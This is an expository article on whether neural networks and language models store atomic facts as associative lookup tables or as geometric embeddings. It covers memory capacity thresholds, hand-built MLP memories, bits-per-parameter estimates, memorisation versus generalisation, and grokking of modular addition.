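# Whether neural networks store facts as compact geometric structure or as memorised associations

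## Two ways a network can hold a fact

A large language model, the kind of program behind today's chat assistants, can give the year of George Washington's birth without consulting any document. Training on text stored the answer somewhere in the billions of numbers that make up the model. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, compare such a model to a database that maps the pair (George Washington, birth year) to 1732. This comparison describes the model's behaviour from the outside, and researchers currently have two quite different accounts of how the model stores an entry internally.

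In the older account, a network stores facts in a lookup table. Each person, place or word has an arbitrary code, and a separate part of the network records which codes go together. Researchers call this associative memory. In the newer account, training arranges the codes so that their positions reflect how the things they stand for are related. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) named this geometric memory. A lay summary of the paper uses bordering countries as an example. The lookup table lists each country beside a neighbour, while the geometric memory resembles an atlas, in which each country is close to the countries it borders.

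The disagreement is about atomic facts, meaning single associations that nobody could infer from the rest of the training data. The capitals of Spain and Japan, for example, don't imply that the capital of France is Paris. By contrast, a network trained on enough sums can learn a rule for addition, and few researchers are surprised when its internal representations of numbers have an orderly arrangement. Atomic facts have no such rule, so a lookup table looks like the obvious way to store them.

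### The parts of a language model

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose adjustable numbers are called weights, or parameters. Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. The network replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that one can picture as an arrow or a point in space. The space has as many dimensions as the list has numbers, which is 16,384 in the model Llama 3.1 405B, according to the textbook's chapter *Transformers*.

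The dot product compares two vectors by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. For vectors of length 1, it equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A weight matrix is a rectangular grid of weights, and multiplying a vector by it produces a new vector. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, vectors pass through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP layer, which processes each position separately using two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear step between them.

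After its last layer, the network takes the dot product of its final vector with a vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each result is a logit, the raw score of one candidate for the next token. Many models reuse their input embeddings for these vectors, which is called weight tying. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The chapter *Large Language Models* gives an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

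Language models are trained with the cross-entropy loss, a measure of error equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. If that token was "all", the loss is about 0.8. With a probability of 0.99 on "all", it would have been 0.01. Gradient descent calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Training repeats this over a great deal of text. Embeddings are weights too and change along with the rest, unless experimenters hold them at their random starting values. These frozen embeddings are a common control in this field because they cannot acquire meaningful positions during training.

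### A table written into a matrix

Theorists of factual recall usually strip all this down to one input u, one candidate answer v and a score, which plays the part of the logit. Write Φ(u) for the embedding of u. In an associative memory the score is

score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

where W is a weight matrix and the small ᵀ only turns a column of numbers on its side so that the multiplication works. The facts are all in W:

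W = Σ Φ(a) Φ(b)ᵀ, with one term for every stored pair (a, b)

Each term is an outer product, a grid whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of Φ(a) times the j-th number of Φ(b). Substituting this sum into the score splits the score into pieces of the form (Φ(u)·Φ(a)) × (Φ(b)·Φ(v)), one for each stored pair. If the embeddings all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, a piece equals 1 when u is a and v is b, and 0 otherwise. The score is therefore 1 for pairs in the table and 0 for pairs outside it.

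The embeddings here are only keys. Any other set of perpendicular vectors would work equally well, and someone who had the embeddings but not W would learn nothing about which facts the network holds.

In practice the vectors cannot all be perpendicular, since a space of d dimensions can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions. Nichani and colleagues therefore draw them at random from a sphere. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each overlap adds only a little noise, and the memory works as long as the right answer still has the highest score. The number of pairs it can store before the noise takes over is its capacity. They also build a version with an MLP layer in place of W, which is still a lookup over arbitrary keys. An earlier paper, *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), similarly described weight matrices as weighted sums of outer products, and showed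 that gradient descent on such a matrix leads to a sum of roughly this form. More recently, *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026), a study of the training method Muon, defines a linear associative memory as a trainable matrix that stores mappings between fixed input and output embeddings.

### Positions in place of a table

The simplest geometric memory has no W at all:

score(u, v) = Φ(u)·Φ(v)

Anything the network holds about u and v must now be in the embeddings. Noroozizadeh and colleagues define both ways of holding facts using a graph, in which entities are points and each fact is a link between two of them. A network has memorised the graph associatively if the logit is high only for linked pairs. It has memorised the graph geometrically if the logit reflects how many links apart two entities are, including pairs that never appeared together in training. The two formulas are the simplest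 cases of these definitions.

Replacing W with the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, turns the lookup formula into the geometric one. The two differ in whether the information about the facts is in W or in the embeddings. An ordinary network trains its embeddings and its other matrices together, so it can store facts in both ways at once. Noroozizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to separate the two kinds of storage in a network with several layers.

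### A ring of six

Six people, A to F, sit at a round table, and the training data contain only the pairs who sit next to each other: A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E, E–F and F–A. No example includes both A and D.

The lookup gives each person a separate axis in six-dimensional space, so that A is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), B is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and so on. If each pair is stored in both directions, W is the seating plan as a grid, with a 1 where row and column are neighbours and a 0 everywhere else. A scores 1 with B and F, but 0 with both C and D, although C is two seats away and D is three. Telling C and D apart would require chaining lookups from A to B, B to C and C to D.

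Now put the six at equal distances on a circle of radius 1:

- A (1, 0)
- B (0.5, 0.87)
- C (−0.5, 0.87)
- D (−1, 0)
- E (−0.5, −0.87)
- F (0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of A and B is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.87, which is 0.5. For A and C it is −0.5, and for A and D it is −1. The same values hold from every other seat: 0.5 at one step, −0.5 at two and −1 at three. Anyone with these coordinates can read off that A and D sit opposite each other, which no training example stated. The six links did imply it, of course. But with the lookup somebody still has to do the combining when the question comes, and with the circle it is already done. (The circle is no lucky guess either: its coordinates are leading eigenvectors of the seating grid, meaning patterns of numbers that multiplication by the grid only rescales.)

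A's dot product with itself is 1, which is higher than its score with either neighbour, so a network that ranked candidates by this score alone would pick A as its own neighbour. Noroozizadeh and colleagues report that networks typically handle this through an extra circuit that suppresses the self-answer, and they set it aside as a detail. One possible correction gives everyone a third number, +1 for A, C and E and −1 for B, D and F, and adds the product of two people's third numbers to their score with a weight of −0.5. Each person's score with themselves then drops to 0.5, and their score with each neighbour rises to 1. If the network scales all the scores up, the softmax puts nearly half the probability on each neighbour, exactly as a scaled-up lookup would. Both stores then fit the training data equally well, so we can't tell from the fit alone which one gradient descent will arrive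 at.

However, the correction means the scores no longer fall steadily with distance, because people two seats apart now score −1 and people three seats apart score −0.5.

### When the geometry is out of sight

To cover cases like this, Noroozizadeh and colleagues also count storage as geometric when the score has the form Φ(u)ᵀΛΦ(v), where Λ is a diagonal matrix that gives each coordinate a weight, which may be negative. This wider definition includes embeddings with enough coordinates to reproduce the links exactly, whose logits may show only the links. The embeddings still contain information about longer distances, but extracting it takes a linear probe, a linear map that researchers train to read a particular piece of information from a network's internal vectors. In the three-number version of the ring, a probe that ignores the third number recovers the circle.

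The geometry may be in a later layer instead of the token embeddings. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, think this is likely in real language models, particularly for entities whose names span several tokens. No single token embedding stands for "George Washington", so a position for him can only form after the network has combined the tokens.

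This widening is reasonable, but it makes geometry too easy to find. A linear map can turn even the lookup's arbitrary axes into a perfect circle, because the map has enough parameters to store all twelve coordinates. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence unless it also works on entities absent from its training data or is too constrained to memorise the answers.

### Structured, far-seeing, compact

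The statement that networks store facts geometrically can mean three things, and evidence for one of them does not carry over to the others.

Geometric storage can mean only that the embeddings are structured rather than arbitrary, which is a modest claim. Suppose each person at the table gets six numbers, one for each link, with a 1 for the two links they belong to. A becomes (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) and B becomes (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Neighbours share one link and score 1, everyone else scores 0, and no W is needed. These embeddings contain the facts, but C and D both score 0 with A, even though C sits closer. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this kind of arrangement a local geometry. They warn that a three-dimensional plot can make a local geometry look global, because the plotting method may itself add global information.

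A stronger claim is that the structure has a global geometry, meaning that it encodes relations never stated in the training data, as the circle does. This geometry can arise only where facts are connected to one another. If the data consist of separate pairs (France with Paris, Japan with Tokyo), there are no distances beyond each pair to represent, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues accept that the lookup view is sufficient for such facts.

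The scores for the ring under each arrangement are as follows.

| Steps apart | Lookup | Circle | Circle with third number | One number per link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the same person) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |

The ring example gives little support to the claim that geometry saves space. With six entities, the lookup stores six pairs and the circle stores twelve coordinates. Noroozizadeh and colleagues calculate that, for a ring of n entities, a list of the pairs takes about n log₂ n bits, while positions on a circle take about 2n log₂(n/2), because each entity needs two coordinates and the grid has to be fine enough to keep neighbours apart. That is roughly 16 bits against 19 for six entities, and 10,000 against 18,000 for a thousand. A lookup that works from either end of a link has to store every pair twice, which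 raises its totals to 31 and 20,000 bits. Either way, the two sizes stay within a factor of two of each other however long the ring gets. There is little room for a more compact scheme, because just specifying the order of a thousand entities around a ring takes about 8,500 bits.

Data that follow a rule can be compressed. A straight line that divides two classes of points takes the same few numbers to describe whether it separates a hundred points or a million, while a table of the points grows with each one added. People usually expect structure to mean compression because of cases like this, but atomic facts lack the redundancy that compression depends on.

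The coordinates in a geometry also have to be more precise as it gets more crowded. With sixty people on the circle, a neighbour scores 0.995 and the person two seats away 0.978, so a small error in the coordinates can rank the wrong person first. Noroozizadeh and colleagues accordingly describe retrieval from a lookup as precise and retrieval from a geometry as approximate.

Ravfogel and colleagues study facts with several relations, such as a person's birthplace, occupation and native language. They store these facts by attribute superposition, in which each person's embedding is approximately the sum of one vector for each attribute. They prove that the embedding dimension needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of people. But every person has an embedding, so the total number of parameters is, as they point out, similar to what a lookup needs. Moving the facts from the MLP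 layer into the embeddings can still reduce computation, since fetching an embedding takes less than multiplying by a large matrix.

### What depends on the answer

*Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, notes that knowledge in a model's weights is often less transparent than knowledge in an external store and harder to edit safely. How much harder depends partly on the form of storage. In a pure lookup, the embeddings are arbitrary, so a researcher looking for one fact can ignore them and study W. A pure geometry has no separate entry for the fact that A is next to B, because that fact follows from the positions of A and B.

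The difference is clearest when a fact changes. Suppose A changes places and now sits next to D and F instead of B and F. In the lookup, subtracting the outer products for A and B and adding those for A and D makes the edit and leaves every other score unchanged. On the circle, E already occupies the only point one step from both D and F. Moving A there gives the right scores with D and F, but it also makes A and E indistinguishable and gives the pair a score of 1, though no fact connects them. Avoiding this requires rearranging other people as well, or adding dimensions.

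A fact is also harder to remove from the circle than from the lookup. Deleting the pair A–B from the lookup sets its score to 0 and changes nothing else. On the circle, the five remaining links keep everyone in the same seat, so A and B still score 0.5. Changing that score requires moving one of them, which disturbs its other relations. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that geometric storage limits both editing and unlearning (the deliberate removal of knowledge from a trained model) for similar reasons, but they leave the question to future work.

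## How many facts a lookup memory can hold

A lookup table with perpendicular embeddings fills up too quickly to be a good explanation of how language models store facts. A network with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 perpendicular keys, so it would use the million weights of W to store 1,000 facts. The table can hold far more facts if the keys are allowed to overlap a little.

### Room for roughly d² pairs

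Suppose W holds p pairs as a sum of outer products, with random vectors of length about 1 for the keys and the answers. When a key comes in, its own pair adds about 1 to the score of the right answer. Every other stored pair adds a small error, which is the product of two accidental overlaps. Two random vectors in d dimensions overlap by about 1/√d, so each error is about 1/d in size. Errors are negative as often as positive, so p of them add up to only about √p/d. With d = 100 and p = 500, that is about 0.22. A typical wrong answer therefore scores 0, give or take 0.22.

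The right answer has to beat every wrong one, though, and among hundreds of candidates one will be unusually lucky. The largest of p random draws from a bell curve is about √(2 ln p) times the curve's spread. For 500 pairs this factor is 3.5, which puts the best wrong answer at 0.79, still below 1. For 1,000 pairs the best wrong answer reaches 1.18 and the memory starts making mistakes. The two scores meet when √(2p ln p)/d = 1, which is the same as

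p ln p / d² = 1/2

This argument is rough, but the threshold is exact in the limit of large d. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) derived it with methods from statistical physics, for a simplified problem in which every key has a separate set of wrong answers. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) then proved it for the original problem. Some matrix W almost certainly retrieves every pair below the threshold, and almost certainly no matrix does above it.

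The logarithm is the natural one, because it comes from the bell curve. For d = 100 the formula becomes p ln p = 5,000, which gives p ≈ 755. Base 2 would give about 550 and base 10 about 1,565. Matrices of this size hold more than the formula predicts. Giorlandino and colleagues saw trained memories exceed the threshold at every dimension they tried, and attribute the excess to corrections that shrink only as fast as 1/ln p. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a more precise formula, d² ≈ p(2 ln p − 3 ln ln p), and fits to their simulations gave a coefficient of −2.97 instead of −3. At d = 100 this formula gives a limit nearer 1,200, if the terms it leaves out are small.

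The plain sum of outer products falls well short of this, reaching only p ln p / d² = 1/8, or about 230 pairs at d = 100. The right answer's score also contains errors, and for some key it will be low when a wrong answer's score is high. The best possible W raises each right answer's score just above the highest wrong one. Barnfield and colleagues show that a small repair is enough. They write all the pairs as outer products using most of the coordinates, then find the few keys that fail or nearly fail. They write extra outer products for those keys into a small reserved block, and the repaired matrix is still a lookup over arbitrary keys.

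The logarithm comes from requiring the right answer to score higher than every competitor. Barnfield and colleagues also consider a memory in which the right answer only needs to beat the average of its strongest competitors, say the top tenth. Their formula then allows about 0.25d² pairs, or 2,500 at d = 100, with a vanishing share of failures. This weaker requirement could be enough in the middle of a deep network, where later layers can still narrow down the candidates.

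These counts cover W alone. At d = 100, W contains 10,000 numbers, while the key and answer vectors for 755 pairs contain 151,000. Nichani and colleagues leave out these vectors because they treat embeddings as shared across a larger network, so they cannot be adjusted to suit a single memory. That is reasonable for a token that takes part in many facts, but it understates the storage the lookup needs when each entity has only one. It also leaves out the possibility that trainable embeddings hold some of the facts.

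### MLP layers and attention

An MLP layer can exceed the d² limit. Its hidden layer can, in effect, raise the overlap between two keys to a power. An accidental overlap of 0.1 becomes 0.01 when squared and 0.001 when cubed, while a key's overlap with itself stays at 1. Many more keys then fit into the same number of dimensions, but this requires a wider hidden layer. Nichani and colleagues prove that an MLP with m hidden units can store about md pairs, up to logarithmic factors. Such an MLP has 2md weights, so the number of facts it can store again grows almost in proportion to the number of weights.

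In a transformer, the key arrives mixed in with other tokens. To model this, Nichani and colleagues place a subject token (France) and a relation token (capital) among noise tokens, and the network must answer with the right third token (Paris). They prove that one attention layer, with or without an MLP layer after it, can answer every such question. The number of weights in either the attention layer or the MLP layer only needs to grow in proportion to the number of facts, again up to logarithmic factors and under some conditions on the network's shape.

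The version without an MLP layer scores each possible answer and outputs the one with the highest score. Attention picks out France and capital and filters out the noise. One lookup then adds a point to every answer that goes with France, such as its president and its capital, and another adds a point to every capital in the data. Only Paris gets two points. In the version with an MLP layer, attention adds the vectors for France and capital together, and the MLP layer looks up the sum.

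Trained networks matched this scaling. Nichani and colleagues trained one-layer transformers of many shapes on random facts and searched for the largest set each could learn with at least 99% accuracy. The size of that set grew linearly with the total number of weights. On a fixed set of 1,024 facts, more attention weights could make up for fewer MLP weights, as long as the network kept enough attention to find the subject and relation.

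### Writing the table by gradient descent

A table that exists on paper might still be out of reach for training. In the simplest case it is very much within reach. Write e for a key's vector and u for the vector of its right answer, and take as the loss minus the sum of all the right answers' scores:

L(W) = −Σ uᵀ W e

The derivative of uᵀWe with respect to W is the outer product u eᵀ, so if W starts at zero, one gradient step of size 1 produces the whole lookup table, W = Σ u eᵀ. Nichani and colleagues use this to show that their linear construction is learnable. The first step on the cross-entropy loss is nearly the same. When W is zero, the softmax gives every answer the same probability, so the step produces the same outer products with the average answer vector subtracted from each u.

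This result depends on the embeddings being frozen and on the network receiving each key without irrelevant tokens. When the network also has to learn which tokens matter, it goes through an intermediate stage in training. Nichani and colleagues analysed a simplified attention layer with perpendicular embeddings and many more subjects than relations. Early in training, the layer uses only the relation, so when asked for the capital of France, it spreads probability over all the capitals. They liken this to hallucination because the answer is plausible but usually wrong. In their experiments, the loss plateaued at this stage before the network learned to use the subject as well.

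The number of facts a network can store also depends on the amount of training data. Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, trained a one-layer transformer for three gradient steps on sequences of random tokens. One token in each sequence determines the answer, and a special vector marks its position. The network must see every token at least once, which takes about V ln V examples for a vocabulary of V tokens. For short sequences, about that many examples are enough to learn the task at the best possible capacity. In longer sequences, the irrelevant tokens obscure the signal, and the network needs more examples or more dimensions.

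More examples can make up for a smaller embedding dimension, and vice versa, because the noise in the gradients shrinks as the product of the two grows. When this noise is the limiting factor, halving the dimension requires at least doubling the number of examples. Packing keys tightly therefore saves weights but makes the table harder to learn. Vural and colleagues prove that a similar trade-off holds for every method that uses only the gradients of the untrained network, and they found similar scaling when they trained to a low loss. The amount of training data may therefore limit how many facts a network stores well before its capacity does.

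### Tables built by hand

Building a working table without any training is a stricter test of our understanding of how an MLP layer could store facts. A counting argument gives the minimum size for such a table. Choosing one of M answers takes log₂ M bits, so F facts need at least F log₂ M bits. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the number of weights must grow at least as fast as F log M. The proven requirement for the MLP construction of Nichani and colleagues is larger by a factor of about (log M)¹¹. A result stated "up to logarithms" omits this factor, but it is enormous in practice.

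Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) closed this gap in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* by giving every answer a short code of only about log M numbers. They get the code by multiplying a vector for the answer by a random matrix. They fill one of the hidden layer's two weight matrices at random and solve a system of linear equations for the other, so that each key produces exactly the code of its answer. A last linear step expands the code into a vector that scores highest with the right answer.

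Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, found a simpler recipe. (Hebbian is an older name for the outer-product rule.) The hidden layer multiplies the key x by two random matrices, A and G, and then multiplies the two results entry by entry:

φ(x) = (Ax) ⊙ (Gx)

The dot product of φ(x) and φ(k) is approximately the square of the dot product of x and k, so accidental overlaps shrink. The output matrix is a sum of outer products, as in the linear memory, with φ(k) in place of the key k. For random embeddings, this table needs on the order of F log F weights to store F facts, which is the best possible rate.

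Even the best hand-built MLPs of Garcia and colleagues, which choose A and G to suit the data, need about 6 to 10 times as many weights as MLPs trained by gradient descent on the same facts, and the construction of Dugan and colleagues needs about 20 times as many. The embeddings are fixed in these comparisons, so training cannot have gained anything by rearranging them into a better geometry. The linear memory has a similar gap, where the best W beats the plain outer-product sum by a factor of four in p ln p and is still a lookup.

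Garcia and colleagues also prove that any MLP of this type is equivalent to an outer-product memory, after a correction for how its hidden features vary together. The theorem is too general to show that trained MLP layers are lookup tables. For any set of inputs varied enough for the correction to exist, the MLP can be rewritten as a memory that pairs each input with whatever output the MLP gives for it. This would be equally true of an MLP that had learned a rule for addition.

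A table also has to work inside a transformer, where attention delivers the key mixed with traces of other tokens. If the right answer scores only slightly higher than the others, a small distortion in the key can produce a wrong one. Garcia and colleagues put fact-storing MLPs into a transformer and found that recall became reliable only once the right answers outscored the others by a clear margin. Dugan and colleagues found that MLPs with more capacity were harder for a transformer to use. Capacity theorems that assume exact keys therefore overstate how many facts a transformer can reliably recall, because a memory at its limit has hardly any margin.

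Both groups found that the arrangement of the embeddings also matters to the lookup. Dugan and colleagues measured how easily the answer vectors can be told apart, and this measure predicted how large an MLP had to be, whether hand-built or trained (R² above 0.97). Crowded vectors need a larger MLP, so if an atlas-like arrangement puts related entities close together, storing other facts about them by lookup could take a larger MLP too. Rescaling the answer vectors to spread them out made the hand-built MLPs up to 32 times smaller in the most lopsided cases, but also more sensitive to distorted keys.

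All of this assumes one right answer per key. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, studied keys with k equally likely answers, as when "the cat sat on the" could continue with "mat", "floor" or "couch". The number of such keys a linear memory can hold falls in proportion to 1/k, up to logarithmic factors, because the memory has to store k associations for each key. Everyone in the ring of six has two neighbours, as does everyone in a longer ring, so a lookup memory can hold about half as many people from a long ring as it could single-answer keys. For most graphs it can hold even fewer points, since each point tends to have more links.

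### Bits per parameter

Studies of whole language models measure storage in bits so that different kinds of data can be compared. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on controlled sets of artificial facts in the form (USA, capital, Washington D.C.) and estimated that the models stored about 2 bits of this knowledge per parameter. They got the same result after rounding each parameter to 8 bits, so the facts took up a quarter of the available space. At this rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which by their estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together.

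In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained hundreds of transformers with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters, and separated what a model stores about its particular training data from what it stores about the process that generated the data. To measure capacity, they used uniformly random data, which has no general patterns to learn. As the dataset grew, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at a value proportional to the model's size.

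The figures of 2 and 3.6 bits are better understood as measuring different things, although *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the second as a refinement of the first. Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts, which a model could also use in later tasks. Morris and colleagues counted every bit by which training had made the random data more predictable, whether or not anyone could query it as a fact. A model of factual text also has to use some weights to connect a name and a relation to an answer, and those weights are not counted as facts. The number of facts a model holds also depends on how long it trains. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues (2024) that memorising all the facts in the public database Wikidata would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

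If a choice among p answers counts as log₂ p bits, the linear memory's threshold of 1/2 comes to 0.72 bits per entry of W. Whole transformers store about three to five times as many bits per parameter, even though their parameter counts include the embeddings. But transformers have nonlinear layers and train all their weights together, so this rough comparison is weak evidence of how they store facts.

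Neither measurement can distinguish a lookup from a geometry. Facts that can't be inferred from one another take a certain number of bits in any format, and any method that doesn't waste most of its weights will store an amount proportional to the number of weights. The theorems and the hand-built MLPs show that a lookup could account for the capacity of language models, but not that trained models contain one. Nichani and colleagues leave that question open for larger models. Garcia and colleagues analyse a single layer and leave the extension to pretrained models to future work.

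### When the memory is full

A natural argument is that limited capacity should push networks towards geometric structure. A lookup memory needs separate capacity for each fact, so a network with too many facts for its weights would need a more compact way to store them, and geometric structure is often more compact.

The argument fails for atomic facts with random answers. Nichani and colleagues prove a lower limit on the loss of any model that has only a fixed number of bits for its facts. For example, 1,000 equally common facts, each with one of 1,024 possible answers, take 10 bits each to store, or 10,000 in total. A model with 5,000 bits must have an average loss of at least about 3.5, the same as if it stored half the answers and guessed the rest. Guessing every answer gives 6.9. The limit applies to every form of storage, including any arrangement of embeddings, as long as the bits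 in trained embeddings count towards the total. When some facts are more common than others, the best policy is to store the common ones and leave out the rest.

Morris and colleagues' results on random data fit this picture, since memorisation reached its plateau and stayed there. But on text, their models memorised until their capacity was full, and as the dataset grew further, they memorised less of the particular training data and began to generalise. They link this to grokking, a delayed change from memorising to generalising. Text has regularities that make many examples predictable at once, so a model short of space can lower its loss by learning them.

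Henighan and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, saw a similar change in very small networks whose inputs combined a fixed set of features. Networks trained on a few examples represented each example as its own direction in the hidden layer, while networks trained on many examples represented the features that way instead. When the hidden layer had only two dimensions, the memorised examples could end up at the corners of a regular polygon. This closely resembles the circle for the ring of six, but the even spacing only kept the examples apart, and examples at neighbouring corners had no particular relation to each other.

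In both cases, the pressure led to structure because the data had structure that saved space. Unconnected atomic facts have no such structure, and storing the ring as a circle takes no less room than listing its links. Capacity alone therefore does not favour the circle, so experiments on memorised graphs are needed to find out whether one appears anyway.

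## When training favours a rule over memorised examples

Networks often learn a rule even when they have plenty of capacity to memorise every example. If this happens because of biases in gradient descent, the same biases might lead networks to store atomic facts geometrically, even when they could memorise those too. To judge whether they could, we need to know why training favours the rule.

### Fitting random labels

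In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed that neural networks can memorise random labels, so classical learning theory's explanation for why trained models work on new data fails for them. According to that explanation, if a family of models is too simple to fit random noise, a member that fits the data has probably found a real pattern. The researchers assigned a random class to every photograph in CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and trained ordinary image-recognition networks on the result. A network with 1.6 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the training photographs and 9.78% on new ones, which is no better than guessing. The same network trained on the true labels also reached 100% on the training photographs, but it classified 86% of new ones correctly. On ImageNet, a much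 larger collection, a network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

The same network can therefore behave like a lookup table or generalise well, depending on the labels. Regularisation, which discourages complicated solutions, explains little of the difference. One regularisation technique, weight decay, shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. When Zhang and colleagues turned off weight decay and another common technique, accuracy on new photographs fell only from 89% to 86%. Some networks also fitted the random labels perfectly with weight decay on. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the same puzzle, that the learning algorithm generalises well although its class of models is not simple.

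Training favours rules partly because networks learn patterns before they memorise. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network from 100 random starts, for one pass through the data each time, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 images. The network classified some real images correctly almost every time and others almost never, as one would expect if it had learned patterns that fit some images better than others. With random noise in place of the images, all the examples were about equally hard. Enlarging the dataset also lengthened training much more for noise than for real data, because a new real image often fits a pattern the network has already learned. Well-tuned regularisation made noise harder to fit but did not hurt performance on real data.

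Even a network trained on random labels does more than memorise arbitrary associations. Arpit and colleagues saw signs of shared patterns when the images were real and only the labels were random, and *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that such networks learn properties of the images that can help or hurt later training. But photographs resemble one another before training starts, whereas the tokens for France and Japan begin with random embeddings, so the network has no such resemblance to exploit.

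Memorising can also help a network generalise. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), Vitaly Feldman argued that real data have a long tail of rare cases, many of which appear only once in the training set. The only photograph of a rare breed of dog might have a wrong label, or it might be the network's only evidence about that breed. The learner cannot tell which, and if rare cases together make up a large share of the data, ignoring them all reduces accuracy more than fitting the occasional error does. The best learner therefore memorises labels that no pattern predicts, even if it prefers patterns where they exist.

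### A grid with a missing number

The bias of gradient descent towards simple patterns is easiest to see in a grid with one unknown entry:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 1 | ? |

A model with one adjustable number for each of four cells is a lookup table. Gradient descent moves three of the numbers to their targets and leaves the fourth at its starting value, because the training error doesn't depend on it.

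Now suppose the model computes the grid as a product W = AB of two 2×2 matrices. Each row of the grid then has an embedding (a row of A), as does each column (a column of B), and each entry is the dot product of its row and column embeddings. These matrices can still produce any number in the missing cell, but if their weights start small, gradient descent produces a number close to 1, which makes the second row half of the first.

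This happens because training strengthens some patterns faster than others. Any grid is a sum of patterns, each the outer product of two vectors, with the vectors of different patterns perpendicular. A pattern's strength is called its singular value, and the grid's rank is the number of patterns in the sum. At the start, the errors that drive training are the three known numbers, with a 0 for the missing cell. This grid of errors has singular values of about 2.92 and 0.68. While the weights are small, they grow exponentially along each pattern at a rate equal to its singular value, so when the weights for the strong pattern have grown a hundredfold, those for the weak one have only tripled. The strong pattern then grows and changes shape until it fits all three known numbers by itself. The only rank-1 grid that fits them has a 1 in the missing cell. By then the errors have almost vanished,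 so the weak pattern stops growing. The smaller the starting weights, the closer the answer comes to 1.

*On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) describes the same order of events in deep linear networks, which are chains of matrices with no nonlinear steps. These networks learn the largest singular values first and memorise noise late. The bias in A and B comes from the small starting weights and from the way the two matrices multiply each other's growth. It doesn't come from a shortage of weights, since A and B have eight weights for three known numbers.

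### Addition on a circle

The strongest case for compact geometry is addition modulo 113, where sums wrap round at 113 as hours do at 12, so 100 + 50 = 37. A full table of the sums has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Each entry is one of 113 numbers and takes about 6.8 bits to store, so the whole table takes about 87,000 bits.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others. After around 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

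The trained network places the numbers on circles. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle

w·a, where w = 2πk/113

Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and the wrapping comes for free because a full turn leads back to the same point. The embeddings supply the sine and cosine of each angle. The attention and MLP layers combine them with the identities from school trigonometry, such as

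cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

The last step computes a logit for each candidate answer c by summing cos(w(a + b − c)) over the frequencies w. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

One circle would be enough in principle, but the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. The network uses five, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wrong answer that comes close on one circle is usually far off on another. If all five circles have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

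Nanda and colleagues found the circles by applying a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves, to the embeddings. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had appreciable strength, and later layers made significant use of five of them. The matrix that turns the MLP layer's output into logits was almost entirely a combination of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of these five frequencies. Interventions confirmed that the network depends on these frequencies. Removing any of the five from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Deleting the ten directions from the MLP layer's output raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a uniform guess.

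This geometry is also compact. Storing ten coordinates for each of 113 numbers takes 1,130 values, less than a tenth of the entries in the table, and the positions follow a formula. A larger modulus would widen the gap, because the table grows with the square of the modulus while the list of positions grows linearly.

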